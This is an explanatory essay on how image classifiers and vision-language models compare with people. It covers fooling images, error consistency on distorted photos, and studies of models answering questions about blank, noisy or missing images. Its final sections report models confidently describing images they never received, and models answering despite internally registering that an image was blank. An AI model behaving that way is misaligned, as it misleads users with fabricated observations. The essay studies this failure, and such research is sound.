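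The detector was right, since none of the photos showed a real face. But people who see a face in an outlet usually know that nobody is there, whereas an ImageNet classifier's output cannot distinguish between an object and something that only looks like one.

### Giving people and networks the same choice

A person who had to choose one of 1,000 labels for static would also give a wrong answer. When people in experiments had to choose labels for fooling images, they agreed with the network more often than they would have by chance. A wrong label is therefore weaker evidence against a classifier than high confidence in that label.

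Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, add that classifiers learn to tell objects from one another, not to tell objects from arbitrary patterns. They therefore designed a test with object-like images and gave people the same two options as the networks.

They used four ImageNet classifiers that had been through adversarial training. For each image, they chose two of these networks and two classes, such as "lion" and "race car". A search program then adjusted the input to an image generator until the first network favoured class *A* and the second favoured class *B*. If *f* and *g* are the two networks' probabilities, the program minimized

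$$L = -\log f(A \mid x) - \log g(B \mid x)$$

If the first network gives "lion" a probability of 0.9 and the second gives "race car" 0.9, the loss is 0.21. If the second gives "race car" only 0.01, the loss rises to 4.71. The generator was trained on ImageNet photos, so its images contained object-like shapes instead of static.

The search produced 1,008 images, and ten of the 60 participants judged each one. Each network's choices matched people's between 48.6 and 51.3 percent of the time on the images aimed at it. A participant's choice matched the majority answer of the other participants at least 85 percent of the time.

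The average of about 50 percent was unavoidable because the two networks always disagreed, so whichever label a person chose matched exactly one of them. But no network did clearly better than the others. If one network's boundaries between classes had matched people's, it would have agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another, and the others would have scored below 50 percent.

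In a second comparison, Reznik and colleagues avoided this problem by testing the images on 17 other adversarially trained classifiers that had not been used to make them.

| Pair | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Two participants | 81.3% |
| A participant and one of the 17 classifiers | 67.3% |
| Two of the 17 classifiers | 67.2% |
| Guessing | 50% |

The 17 classifiers were clearly better than chance, but a typical classifier agreed with a person 14 points less often than another person did. That gap probably overstates the difference on ordinary photos, because the search selected images that confuse this type of network. Nobody has run an equivalent search for images that confuse one particular person. The study also leaves out networks without adversarial training, many of which are more accurate on ordinary photos.

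### Overlap between mistakes

Two systems can have the same accuracy and fail on different pictures. Xu and colleagues compared people's mistakes on distorted photos with those of networks, using answers already collected in experiments with 16 object categories. Since there is no natural way to equate an amount of blur with a loss of contrast, they ranked distortions by how much each lowered human accuracy.

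They converted each person's accuracy *a* to $l = \log\frac{a}{1-a}$, which spreads out values near 0 and 1, and computed

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{l}_{\text{distorted}} - \bar{l}_{\text{clear}}}{s_{\text{clear}}}$$

The bars denote averages over people, and $s_{\text{clear}}$ is the standard deviation between people on undistorted photos. Suppose people's average on clear photos is 3, or 95 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A distortion that lowers the average to 1, or 73 percent, scores −4, whether it is blur or noise.

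The 65 combinations of distortion and strength fell into four groups. Xu and colleagues left the hardest group out of the comparison with networks because people were only guessing. If neither people nor networks can recognize anything, we can learn little from their mistakes about how they see.

One of their two measures, error consistency, asks how often two observers are right and wrong on the same photos, beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance:

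$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{observed}} - c_{\text{chance}}}{1 - c_{\text{chance}}}$$

If two observers are each right on 80 percent of photos and their mistakes are unrelated, they would both be right or both be wrong on 68 percent of the photos. If the actual figure is 84 percent, halfway from 68 to 100, κ is 0.5. The other measure is how often two observers give the same wrong label when both are wrong.

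When Xu and colleagues combined the two measures, no network matched people as closely as people matched one another. Models trained on images and text, such as CLIP (2021) and BLIP (2022), were the most consistently similar to people. Convolutional networks were more similar to people than vision transformers were on moderately difficult photos, but less similar on very difficult ones. With strong blur or uniform noise, the error consistency between convolutional networks and people was close to zero.

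Only four people judged each condition. The families of networks differed in both training data and design, so the ranking doesn't show which of the two caused the differences. Vision transformers were often more accurate than convolutional networks on clear photos, but their mistakes on mildly distorted photos were less like people's.

Error overlap also does not measure skill. A network that made no mistakes would share none with people, but it would not be worse than them at recognizing images. These results are evidence against the claim that networks recognize images in the same way as people. Accuracy on each kind of image is a better test of whether networks recognize images as well as people do.

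### Models that describe images in words

A chat model that accepts images can reply that a picture is blank or shows only noise, so a forced choice can't excuse its mistakes unless the question imposes one. In tests from 2025 and 2026, some models often failed to give this reply, and the wording of the question had a large effect on whether they did.

Chen and colleagues showed three small models patches of a single flat colour and asked them to choose from "human", "animal", "cartoon", "alien" and "other". When the prompt gave only these names, Qwen2-VL-2B (2024) never chose "human". When the prompt defined the categories as kinds of face, with "other" for anything else, it chose "human" for all 400 patches. LLaVA-1.5 (2023) chose "human" for 12 percent of the patches with the first prompt and for none with the second. SmolVLM (2024) never chose "human" with either prompt.

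Qwen2-VL also made this error outside multiple choice. When asked to describe 20 of the flat patches in a few words, it described a person in every one, including "a person standing in a room with a white wall".

A larger relative, Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025), also tends to answer questions about pictures that contain nothing. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) replaced the photos in a set of visual questions with plain or random images. The model answered instead of declining for 72.6 percent of black images, 73.2 percent of white, 73.6 percent of noise and 74.6 percent of grey. Noise drew answers about as often as blank images did, which suggests that the model wasn't mistaking random patterns for objects. It probably relied on the question, which implied that there was something to see.

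*To See or To Please* (2026) tested nine models on blank images and found that they made up answers between 1.1 and 99.4 percent of the time, depending on the model. The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal values, and these could tell blank images from real ones at every layer. The models' internal values therefore contained the information that an image was blank, even when their answers didn't reflect it.

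The same problem can affect actions. In a driving test, *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026) replaced the view of the road with a grey rectangle. SmolVLM kept its original decision for 90.3 percent of frames, but for only 9.7 percent when it received no image. MiniCPM-V 4.5 (2025) changed its decision every time the image was blank or noisy. This shows that the blank image affected its output, but not that it chose a safe action.

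Larger commercial models often describe images they were never given. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) asked models questions about pictures without attaching any. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, all released in 2025, confidently described visual details more than 60 percent of the time on average. With extra instructions of the kind benchmarks often use, most models did so 90 to 100 percent of the time.

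Some questions make this failure more likely. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) gives an example in which GPT-5 answered "a person's arm" when asked what was visible in a missing image. The question offered four objects and requested a single phrase, so it forced a choice, as a classifier's fixed labels do. A missing image also differs from static because it contains no visual input to misinterpret, so these tests measure whether a model detects that the image is missing before answering.

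These failures also affect what we can conclude from a benchmark score. ImageNet at least required networks to use the images, but models can score well on some visual benchmarks without them. Asadi and colleagues tested four commercial models from 2025 on six visual benchmarks and found that the models kept 70 to 80 percent of their usual accuracy, on average, without the images. They then trained a small text-only model on questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat radiologists by more than 10 percent on average without receiving any X-rays.

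*Seeing without Looking* (2026) removed a random 75 percent of the image data that two models received, and accuracy on a test of whether named objects were present fell by only about 3 percent. The remaining quarter came from all over the picture and may have been enough to identify most objects, so this result is easier to explain away than the previous one.

The argument about ImageNet applies only in part to chat models. A fixed list of labels no longer explains the failures, because these models can answer that an image shows nothing, and some nearly always do. But a high benchmark score still doesn't show that a model will identify a blank image as blank, or even that it used the image to answer. The commercial models in these tests all have successors, whose error rates may be quite different. A fair comparison would show people and models the same static and ask both an open question,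 such as "What is in this picture?", because a question about a car's colour implies that there is a car.
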